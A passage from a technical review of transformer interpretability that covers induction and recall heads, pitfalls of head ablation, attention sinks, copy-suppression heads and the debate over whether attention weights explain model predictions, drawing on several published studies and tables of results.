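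In a third task, Xu gave models two sentences of the form "Anna lives in Oslo" and then asked where one of the people lives. In Pythia 1B, the five heads that attended most strongly to the right city put 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention on it, but they also put 0.20 to 0.34 on the wrong city. Removing these heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. A measure that subtracts attention to wrong candidates would have shown how weakly these heads selected the right city.

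Four of the five were mainly attention sinks, and Xu suggests that their normal output to the residual stream was interfering with the answer. Leaving sinks out of such searches worked in Pythia 1B, where the five best remaining heads turned out to help. In OLMo 1B, it would have excluded useful heads, because the top five were all sinks and three of them helped the model when Xu tested them one by one.

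### What removing a head can establish

Researchers usually test whether a head matters by removing it. In Xu's tables, removing all four secret-code heads lowers accuracy by 69 points, so they matter as a group. Removing each one alone lowers it by 1, 4, 7 and 25 points. Those drops add up to 37 points, about half of 69, so when one head is removed, the others partly make up for it.

Another training run shows that a search can miss heads that matter. The search in that run picked four heads in the last two layers, and removing them lowered accuracy from 53% to 27%. Removing the first run's four first-layer heads from the same network lowered accuracy to 25%. Neither removal shows what the heads write. To find that out, Xu would have to change the code while holding attention fixed.

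The result of a removal also depends on how researchers carry it out, as Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found in GPT-2 small. This model has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. If $z_h$ is the average of value vectors that head $h$ collects, the attention part of a layer adds

$$\sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

to the residual stream. Removing the fourth head means setting $z_4$ to zero before the sum. An existing program instead set coordinates 193 to 256 of the finished sum to zero. Those coordinates mix contributions from all twelve heads, so the program removed a slice of everything and no head in particular.

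Huang ran both versions on prompts that give four random words and then repeat the first three. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The difference comes from a bug, but the faulty version still produced a plausible-looking ranking.

With the correct version, Huang chose the top five heads on half of the prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. For random sets of five heads, the average drop was 0.03. None of 1,000 such sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five, so the model did depend on these heads.

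It is much less clear whether they were specifically copying heads. Huang also measured the damage to an arithmetic task and subtracted it. The difference was 0.14 for the chosen heads, and 7.8% of random sets had a difference at least as large. In a larger repeat, the difference fell to 0.06, and 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. Without the arithmetic comparison, the first result would have been mistaken for a discovery of copying heads.

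*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) lists the heads with the strongest induction attention in the same model. They are in layers 5, 6 and 7, counting from 0. None of them is in Huang's top five, four of which are in layers 0 and 1 and one in layer 11. The different prompts may explain part of this mismatch, but early heads also do basic work that almost every task needs. In OLMo 1B, removing five random first-layer heads lowered accuracy on continuing sequences such as weekdays by 58 points on average. When a single induction head is removed, other heads may easily make up for the loss.

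Wang's own experiments support this second part. The test uses 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and the gain is the drop in loss from the first block to the second. Wang removed heads by replacing each one's output with its average instead of zero, because later layers may depend on the constant part of that output. For each model, Wang removed the five heads with the strongest induction attention. In a separate test, Wang removed a larger group of heads that a calculation on the weights had grouped for writing to and reading from similar directions in the residual stream.

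| Model | Gain lost without the five heads | Heads in the larger group | Gain lost without the group | Gain lost without random heads, same number as the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 32 | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
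| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

(A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the repeated block worse than the first.)

The five heads account for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The top figure comes from GPT-Neo, which Wang doesn't count as evidence because removing random heads also damages it badly. Without GPT-Neo, the highest figure is 60.8%. GPT-2 medium kept copying almost normally without the five heads, and its loss on the repeated block rose only from 0.20 to 0.62. Five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, which may have more than five induction heads. But size doesn't fully explain the differences, because Pythia 2.8B has the most heads in the table and still lost 41% of the gain.

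In GPT-2 small, the head that attends most clearly to the preceding token also has the output that best fits what the induction heads read. Removing it alone reduced the gain by 1.9%. Removing the other 24 non-induction heads in the group reduced it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduced it by 72.9%. A researcher who tested only the first head would have concluded that key copying hardly matters.

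Comparing against one random set of heads isn't enough, because results vary widely between sets. In Pythia 1B, Xu removed one random set of heads from the same layers as the induction heads, and accuracy on the induction test rose from 4% to 36%. Eight other random sets gave accuracies from under 1% to 28%, with an average of 8%.

Accuracy can hide effects when it is close to 0% or 100%. In OLMo 1B, removing the induction heads lowered accuracy from 1% to 0.05%, or from 20 correct sequences out of 2,000 to one. A large effect can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. In OLMoE, removing the heads that attend to the repeated name in the sentences about Mary and John hardly changed accuracy, but it shrank the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95.

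### Evidence to ask for, from weakest to strongest

1. Attention to the right token that is well above the uniform level and above the attention to wrong candidates. This shows where a head could be getting information.
2. A fall in the right token's log-probability when researchers remove the head, on examples they didn't use to choose it. The fall should be larger than for many random sets of heads from the same layers, and an unrelated task should suffer less. This shows that the model depends on the head, though a small fall may only mean that other heads took over.
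3. A head output that raises the score of the attended token, and an answer that follows the value token when researchers change it and hold attention fixed. This is evidence of output copying.
4. Recovery from a changed key when researchers restore the vector at the value position. This is evidence of key copying.
5. Recovery when they restore only the later head's key vector there, and none when they restore its value vector or a key vector elsewhere. This shows that the head selects by means of the copied key.
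6. The same interventions at checkpoints before, during and after the rise in attention. Cheng and colleagues followed the effects of key copying and selection through pretraining in this way, so it is feasible in models of moderate size. To find out whether a missing step was holding back the ability, researchers also have to control that step during training, as Singh and colleagues did by clamping.

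## Why can a large attention weight have little effect on the output?

An attention weight only multiplies a vector, so high attention to the right token is weak evidence of how the head affects the output. That vector may be close to zero, or it may lower the score of the token the head attends to.

### Weight times size

A head's output is a sum with one term for each token:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j$$

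Suppose a head attends to two tokens, A and B:

| Token | Attention weight | Size of $f(x)$ | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| B | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |

B gets a ninth of A's weight but contributes almost seven times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues introduced this correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). They proposed measuring the length of $\alpha f(x)$ instead of $\alpha$ alone, and tested it on BERT. Within a typical head, the length of $f(x)$ varied by about 22% around its average. In one head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

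The correction matters most for the separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input. Earlier researchers had noticed that this token gets a lot of attention, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators with larger weights tended to have shorter transformed vectors, which offset the weights. The rank correlation was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Very common words also had short vectors, although their attention weights were no lower than those of rare words.

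A second test used attention in a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to the German word it came from. In the best layer, picking the German word with the largest contribution instead of the largest weight lowered the error rate from 29.8% to 25.0%. This gain is modest, since the weight-based error rate had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across five training runs.

Length alone ignores direction, so two long vectors that cancel both look important. *Contribution Weights* (2026) refines the measure by adding direction. An older refinement, which Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) take from Ferrando and colleagues (2022), compares each contribution $z$ with the total $r$:

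$$\text{proximity}(z, r) = \max\left(\|r\|_1 - \|z - r\|_1,\ 0\right)$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, and a contribution's share is its proximity divided by the sum of all proximities. In one dimension, contributions of 0.8 and 0.2 get shares of 0.8 and 0.2, as they should. But the measure breaks down when large contributions mostly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2 also add up to 1, but both get a proximity of zero.

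In a training trace, ignoring size can hide learning or invent it. If query-to-value attention stays at 0.1 while the size of $f(x)$ grows from 0.05 to 3, the trace is flat but the contribution has grown sixtyfold. If the weight rises from 0.1 to 0.9 while the size falls from 3 to 0.05, the trace looks like success, but the contribution has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.045. A better quantity to plot is

$$\alpha_{q,v}\; u^\top W_O W_V x_v$$

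where $u$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the right answer's score. Leaving aside the final normalisation, this is how much the head's attention to the right value token directly changes that score, and it can be negative.

### How a head does nothing

Softmax weights sum to 1, so a head has to attend to something. When no token is relevant, it can put its attention on a token whose value vector is short, usually the first one in the sequence. Suppose the first token gets a weight of 0.98 and its $f(x)$ has size 0.02, while the other tokens share the remaining 0.02 and their $f(x)$ vectors each have size 3. The head's output then has size at most 0.08, even though its low attention entropy would make it one of the sharpest heads in the network.

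Such attention sinks are common. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the token that marks the beginning of the sequence. They also describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The head's value vector is longest at the apostrophe and shortest at the first token, so its output is large when it attends to the apostrophe and very small when it attends to the first token. This head is in Gemma's first layer, whereas Xu found no sinks in the first two layers of three other models, so the layers where sinks can form may depend on the model.

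One explanation for sinks is that some tasks can't be solved accurately with softmax attention without them. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, studied a task in which the network must output zero at every position except one. At that position, which holds a trigger token, it must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first. If a single-layer network gave ordinary tokens a noticeable share of its attention at the other positions, $W_O W_V$ would have to shrink those tokens almost to zero to keep the output at zero. But it can't, because the same matrices must reproduce the tokens' average at the trigger. So any single-layer network that solves the task accurately must put nearly all its attention on the first token when there is no trigger. For networks with several layers, the proof shows only that a sink appears in at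 least one layer and at one position. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, solves the task without a sink.

A sink is convenient in this task because the first token has a marker and no content of its own. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from language models with 7 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Some of these models had a gate, a learned factor that scales the attention output up or down.

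| Gate | Heads that are sinks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% |
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% |
| One per channel, computed from the current vector | 4.5% |

The models predicted text about equally well in all four cases. Most sinks disappeared once a model could directly reduce a head's output depending on the input. This supports the view that models use sinks to turn heads off when they have no direct way to do so.

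Barbero and colleagues give another reason why switching heads off is useful. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and in a deep network too much mixing can make the vectors at different positions nearly alike. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change affected other positions much more if they had also removed the first token. This suggests that the first token helps limit mixing, but a model that normally sees a beginning token may behave oddly without one for other reasons.

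The two groups disagree about whether training on longer contexts strengthens sinks. Barbero and colleagues predict that it does and report that their own training runs confirm this. Sun and colleagues found almost no difference between maximum lengths of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. When they computed the training loss only at positions from 2,048 to 4,096, the share of sinks fell to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant words when those heads use only nearby ones.

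*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sinks in the smallest GPT-2 model to a constant that the model adds to every query vector. The constant matches the key vector at position 1, which raises that position's score for every query. Setting the constant to zero lowered the average attention to position 1 from 0.56 to 0.25. Giving position 1 the position vector of position 2 lowered it to 0.02, while deleting the first word's own vector changed nothing. Many models have sinks without such a constant, so this can't be the only way sinks form.

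A sink can also cancel the contributions of other tokens. *Contribution Weights* reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the sink's value vector points away from those of ordinary tokens. For example, a weight of 0.95 on a sink with value −0.1 contributes −0.095, which almost cancels the 0.1 from a weight of 0.05 on tokens with value 2. When the experimenters set the sink's value to zero, near-zero outputs shifted towards the ordinary tokens. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes these sinks, which keep a head's output small, from broadcast sinks, whose value vectors have a normal size. In a two-layer model trained to pass one token's information to all positions, the first layer used a broadcast sink to do so.

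Attention to the first token is therefore an unreliable sign that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared twelve possible signs in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the heads that looked least active to zero, then measured accuracy on a broad multiple-choice exam. When they chose heads by first-token attention, they could switch off an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. When they used the best of the other eleven signs for each model, they could switch off 12.2%. The second figure is biased upward because the best sign was chosen using the same exam, and in three models first-token attention did slightly better. The size of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer was the best sign in eight of the 14 models.

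During training, an attention sink can look like a recall circuit forming. In a one-layer transformer studied in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), attention to the first token grew while that token's value vector shrank. A plot of entropy or of the largest attention weight would show attention concentrating, even though the head was learning to add almost nothing to the output.

Tracking the labelled query-to-value weight avoids that mistake, but it can make selection look weaker than it is. Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the sink, 0.08 to the right value token and 0.02 to everything else. A weight of 0.08 suggests that selection has barely begun. But the right token gets 80% of the attention outside the sink, and with the sizes used above it contributes 0.24 to the output, compared with 0.018 from the sink. Plotting the sink's weight separately helps, as does comparing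 the size of the head's output on sequences with and without a matching key. If a selection head uses the sink to keep its output small when nothing matches, its output should be much larger when there is a match.

### A position holds more than its own word

After the first layer, the vector at a position can contain information from every earlier position. Position 1 is the exception because the causal mask lets it attend only to itself. Ran-Milo and colleagues relied on this to isolate what GPT-2's first layer adds for position alone, and they warn that their comparison would not make sense at any other position.

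Recall depends on this mixing. In the eleven-token example, the final Z would attend to position 8 just as strongly if the token there were B instead of Y, because the second-layer head matches on the copied Z. The token at position 8, whose letter appears in an attention plot, affects only what the head outputs.

Multiplying attention weights across layers reveals some of these indirect routes. If position 8 gives position 7 a weight of 0.9 in the first layer, and position 11 gives position 8 a weight of 1 in the second, the route from 7 through 8 to 11 has a strength of 0.9, even if 11 gives 7 no weight in the second layer. Barbero and colleagues add up these products over all routes and heads to bound how much a change in one token can affect the final vector at another position.

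The bound treats the attention weights as fixed, so it would miss the most important effect in recall. If the Z at position 7 becomes a Q, the main consequence is that the query stops attending to position 8, and no product of fixed weights can capture that change.

Attention in a later layer can therefore stay the same during training while the computation behind it changes, as in the 2025 experiment by Singh and colleagues, where the network changed its method in the first layer. Researchers can detect such changes by altering one token at a time at each checkpoint. In the standard circuit, altering the token before the value should redirect the query's attention, whereas altering the value token should change the answer but not the attention.

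### Heads that lower the score of what they attend to

Given the text "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of the smallest GPT-2 model raise the score of "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. A head in layer 10 (counting from 0) then attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour and argued that it is the head's main function.

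The effect can be large. If full attention to a token would lower its score by 2, a weight of 0.8 lowers it by 1.6, which cuts the token's odds against any other token to about a fifth of what they were.

McDougall and colleagues first checked the head's matrices. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the token is among the ten whose scores fall the most when the head attends to it. The same was true in 78% of the cases in ordinary web text where the head attended strongly to a token.

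They then kept only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token's score, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. This preserved 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions. The evidence for this head's role is unusually thorough because it covers general text and not just one task. The paper doesn't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

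A suppressing head could easily mislead someone tracking recall during training. It responds to a prediction that earlier layers have already made, so its query-to-value attention could rise with accuracy as soon as other heads learn to find the answer. That rise would look like the selection step, even though the head was making the right answer less likely.

Such heads also distort removal experiments. Suppose a copying head raises the right answer's score by 3 and a suppressing head responds by lowering it by 1. Removing the copying head also leaves the suppressing head with nothing to suppress, so the score falls by only 2 and the copying head seems less important than it is. When McDougall and colleagues removed three heads that copy the right name in the sentences about Mary and John, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation that followed.

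The formula with $u$ above corrects for this by measuring the sign of a head's effect as well as its size. Bouger and colleagues studied a classifier that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, and multiplied each head's direct effect on the classifier's decision by the head's share of the residual stream. For correctly detected attacks, removing the top six heads by this combined score did more damage than removing the top six by direct effect alone. For harmless text it did less, so weighting by size didn't clearly help. They also found that the same head could push towards "attack" on some inputs and "harmless" on others, which averaging over all inputs would hide.

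### When a larger network becomes unreadable

The small recall networks are easy to interpret partly because one layer copies the keys and another does the selection. A blog post from June 2026, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a similar task in which this arrangement did not always hold. The network received a row of one-bit memory cells and an address, and had to output the bit at that address. With a small memory, one layer gathered the address and the next attended sharply to the right cell. With a larger memory and more layers, attention from the final position barely concentrated on the right cell for most addresses.

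The larger network could still do the task. When the experimenter flipped the bit in the addressed cell, the output changed with it about 99.5% of the time. Flipping the bit in any other cell changed the output about 0.5% of the time. The experimenter then used patching to trace how the information travelled. After flipping the addressed bit, they restored the original residual stream at one layer and position at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. The places where it did formed a path from the addressed cell towards the output position over several layers.

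The post doesn't say exactly how the heads divided the work, and the data ruled out two simple guesses, including the idea that each head handles its own range of addresses. But a made-up example shows that accurate lookup doesn't need sharp attention. Take 100 cells and two heads:

| | Weight on the right cell | Weight on each other cell | Output scaled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 1 |
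| Head 2 | 0.010 | 0.010 | −0.9 |
| Combined effect | 0.100 | 0 | |

Head 2 attends to everything equally and subtracts the background that head 1 picks up. Their combined output depends only on the right cell, though neither head gives it more than 11% of its attention. A later layer can amplify that output.

The post is weak evidence. It doesn't give the size of the memory, the size of the networks or the number of runs, and because the memory and the depth grew together, we can't tell which one made the attention hard to read. Its claim that the network reads "exactly the addressed cell" is also a little too strong. With 200 other cells, an error rate of 0.5% would mean on average one wrong cell could change the answer.

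It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because the effect of removing the top induction heads varied widely even among the larger models in Wang's tests.

If larger networks spread recall over more heads, a flat query-to-value trace doesn't prove that a network has failed to learn recall, and a lower final weight in a larger network doesn't prove that it recalls less well. The flip test avoids both errors and takes little enough compute to run at every checkpoint. Researchers change the value token of the queried pair and check that the answer changes to match, then change another pair's value token and check that the answer stays the same. If the network passes while every attention trace is still flat, researchers can use patching to find which layers and positions carry the information.

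## Can attention patterns explain or predict what a model does?

The flip test needs no attention weights, but researchers still look at attention patterns for different reasons. Some want a faithful explanation of one output. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a movie review suggests that this word made the model call the review negative, but it may not have. Others want a clue to a mechanism, as when attention to the preceding token leads them to test for key copying. A pattern may also help predict behaviour, if models that have it tend to treat new inputs differently from models that lack it. Evidence against one use doesn't necessarily count against the others.

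### Different attention, same prediction

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) began a dispute over whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. The paper tested whether the weights agree with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights lead to a different prediction, both of which should be true if the weights explain predictions.

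Their main model was a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, not a transformer. The BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produced a vector at each word. The attention layer averaged these vectors, and an output layer turned the average into a prediction. The tasks were text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

They measured a word's importance by the gradient, which is how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that word's input. They then compared the words' rankings by attention and by gradient using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half. The average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Even at 0.47, the two rankings order more than a quarter of the pairs differently. When the network processed each word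 separately before the attention layer, τ was between 0.48 and 0.84.

Next they kept the vectors fixed and changed only the attention weights. The model gave one negative review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with high attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random typically changed that probability by 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and found a set with high attention on "was" instead.

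A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. The prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\left(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the score that the output layer would give to the vector at word $t$ alone, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. A score of −4.6 gives a probability of 0.01. If the BiLSTM has spread the negative signal through the review, the vectors at "waste" and "was" may both score about −4.6, and it makes no difference which one gets the attention. The heat map then correctly shows which vector the layer used, but not which word made that vector negative.

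There were exceptions. In hospital records, a few words are strong evidence of diabetes, and shuffling the attention changed many of the positive diagnoses.

### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of which words those vectors came from. Using models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, they set one weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

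In the recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the sentence with the most attention usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision, even though the average document had only 4 to 16 sentences. The model may still have used the top sentence in these documents, since other sentences can provide the same information. If several sentences show that a question is about sport, the model can still classify it correctly after any one of them is removed.

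To get around this, Serrano and Smith removed items one by one until the decision changed. They compared several orders of removal, including by attention weight, by gradient and at random. Removing by attention often changed the decision sooner than removing at random. But in every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, removing by gradient changed the decision sooner than removing by attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

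Both studies therefore found that attention was a better guide when each vector still represented its own word.

### Could a trained model have produced those weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had shuffled or optimised the weights separately for each text, without retraining the model, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights. Their search was also loosely constrained, since the average movie review in their data has 179 words and the weights only had to preserve one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide one explanation even if others exist.

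They first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. With uniform attention, F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) on two news-sorting tasks fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Shuffling attention could hardly lower scores on these tasks, so they dropped both.

For the other four datasets, they trained an adversary, a complete model that had to match the original model's predictions while attending differently. Its loss was

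$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$, and the second rewards a difference in attention. On all four datasets, they found adversaries that classified about as well as the original. The distance between the two attention patterns averaged 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale where patterns with no overlap score 0.69. So a trained model can produce alternative attention patterns, although keeping the predictions the same was harder than when Jain and Wallace adjusted the attention for each text separately.

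Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights pick out informative words, this network should classify better with them than with uniform weights.

| Dataset | Original model | Original with uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
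|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Short movie reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Long movie reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on every dataset, while the adversary's were worse than uniform weights on both sets of reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary training finds meaningful attention patterns.

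The test is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The adversaries in the last column scored 0.815 and 0.905 on the two sets of reviews when they used their own recurrent networks, so their attention worked well there. A recurrent network can move information to whichever words the attention layer selects, but the simple network can't. An adversary's attention could therefore accurately show which vectors the adversary used and still be useless to a network that processes each word separately. The test shows that normal attention tends to fall on informative words, which makes it a useful clue, but it doesn't show that attention explains a particular output.

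Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation people want. A plausible explanation makes sense to a reader, while a faithful one reflects how the model reached its prediction. They also wrote that their adversarial models should make people cautious about treating attention as the only faithful explanation.

### What carries over to transformers

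Most of this evidence comes from recurrent classifiers with one attention layer. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of the later contributions to the debate, and only 9 of its 22 experimental papers include a transformer. Serrano and Smith warned that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently.

Transformers do have the problem of mixed information in every layer after the first, and they can also give a large attention weight to a tiny vector.

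Shuffling attention often changes a model's output little, but this doesn't hold for every task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) gives one reason, arguing that attention over a single text acts as a gate that lets more or less of each word through. The classifiers of Serrano and Smith, for example, used the same learned query vector for every text. In recall, the query vector depends on the query token, and each position holds a different answer. If a head in the eleven-token example copied from the R at position 6 instead of the Y at position 8, it would raise the score of the wrong letter.

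According to *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the gating study found that attention agreed with other importance measures and with human judgement in tasks that compare two texts. This agreement isn't consistent across such tasks, because Jain and Wallace found low correlations between attention and other importance measures in question answering too. But Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that randomly shuffling the attention weights had much more effect on question answering about news articles than on the classification tasks.

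Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in language models directly by adding a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head. The largest bonus, 2.0, raised average attention to these tokens by 16% to 24% in the models they checked. This had no clear effect on GPT-2 or a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. It may have harmed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and its effects on OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they get.

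That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A bonus of 2 multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus, so a rise of at most 24% is surprisingly small unless these tokens already had most of the attention. Dangal and Shakya measured the rise only at a distance of five tokens, but the predictions they tested depended on distances of 40 to 90. They also gave the bonus to a whole class of words, whereas in the small networks described earlier it went to the exact positions the task needed and greatly shortened the plateau.

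Concentrated attention isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation of what a model does. Bibal and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Meister and colleagues in which training models towards sparser attention generally made the attention weights agree less with other importance measures.

### Bracket matching with many attention patterns

The 2019 dispute was mainly about single outputs. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether researchers can infer a transformer's algorithm from its attention patterns. In their task, the model gets the start of a string made of several types of brackets, such as "( [ ] (", and has to predict which brackets can come next. The only closing bracket allowed here is ")", because the last unmatched opening bracket is "(".

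An obvious way to match brackets is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner appears. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last unmatched opening bracket. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer can solve the task without this attention pattern.

Their theorem covers two-layer transformers with a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and its depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. The second layer then has to satisfy a balance condition. When the last token is a closing bracket, any matched pair earlier in the string must contribute nothing overall:

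$$e^{s_{\text{open}}}\, W_V x_{\text{open}} + e^{s_{\text{close}}}\, W_V x_{\text{close}} = 0$$

Here $s_{\text{open}}$ and $s_{\text{close}}$ are the two brackets' attention scores, and the equation ignores a component that the normalisation step removes. The proof relies on the fact that inserting a matched pair never changes the correct prediction. If the pair's contribution were not zero, inserting the same pair enough times would make it outweigh the information about the unmatched brackets.

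This condition fixes the ratio between the two attention weights in each pair but says little about how attention is divided between pairs. Even uniform attention can satisfy it. Suppose the value vectors of matching brackets are exact opposites. With equal weights, the string "( [ ] (" gives a sum proportional to

$$v_{(,1} + v_{[,2} - v_{[,2} + v_{(,2} = v_{(,1} + v_{(,2}$$

where the number is the depth. Only the unmatched opening brackets are left, and the feed-forward part can read off the deepest one. The attention pattern is the same for every string of a given length, so it gives no hint of this method.

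The proof that the condition is necessary assumes that every bracket has a nonzero value vector after the mean is removed and that the model predicts optimally at every length. To show that the condition is sufficient, Wen and colleagues construct a six-layer feed-forward part whose width grows with the square of the number of bracket types and the square of the maximum depth. Attention can be uninformative in this construction partly because the feed-forward part does so much of the computation.

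They also trained ordinary two-layer transformers with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not develop stack-like attention. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When they fixed a minimal first layer, the difference fell to 0.24. The theorem allows many patterns, but training produced similar ones when the first layer was fixed this way.

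Another theorem in the paper shows that one can approximate any smaller transformer by deleting weights from a sufficiently large random one. Two networks that do different things can therefore contain an identical weight matrix, and studying that matrix alone would not distinguish them. Deleting weights from a random network is very different from normal training, so the theorem does not show that this is common.

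These results make attention patterns weaker evidence when used alone. Wen and colleagues say the results don't contradict work on circuits, which examines how components act together. Recall also allows fewer attention patterns to work than bracket matching does. A sum over all brackets can keep the information needed for the next prediction, but a uniform average of a recall list doesn't record which value belongs to which key. Dong and colleagues' network with fixed random attention did little better than guessing at recall.

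The balance condition did help to predict behaviour on longer strings. Models that came closer to satisfying it were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and training models towards balance raised this accuracy. However, checking the condition requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights.

### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Attention weights alone were enough for some predictions in a study by Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of round brackets as valid or invalid. The training strings fitted two different rules:

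| String | Same number of "(" and ")" | Properly nested | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( ) | Yes | Yes | Training |
| ( ( | No | No | Training |
| ) ( | Yes | No | Testing on new data |

A model could answer perfectly on familiar data by learning either to count or to check nesting. The transformers had one, two or three layers with two or four heads per layer, and they differed in random seed and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their answers differed on new ones. Sixty-six models accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. The nesting rule requires rejecting every new string. Twenty-eight models rejected at least 90% of them, but only three of those rejected them all. Another 18 classified new strings by their first symbol.

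Li and colleagues then looked at attention from the end of each familiar string. They marked a position as a violation if there had been more closing than opening brackets up to that point. In "( ) ) (", only position 3 is a violation. Some heads consistently separated violations from other positions:

- **Violation-detecting heads** attend to the violations.
- **Sign-matching heads** attend to the violations if the final position is one, and otherwise to the other positions. The new strings all end with equal counts, so a head that kept to this pattern would attend to positions 1, 2 and 4 in the example.

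None of the one-layer models had such a head. Among the 180 deeper models, 96% of those that had one on familiar data rejected more than half of the new strings. However, 32% of the models that rejected most new strings had no such head.

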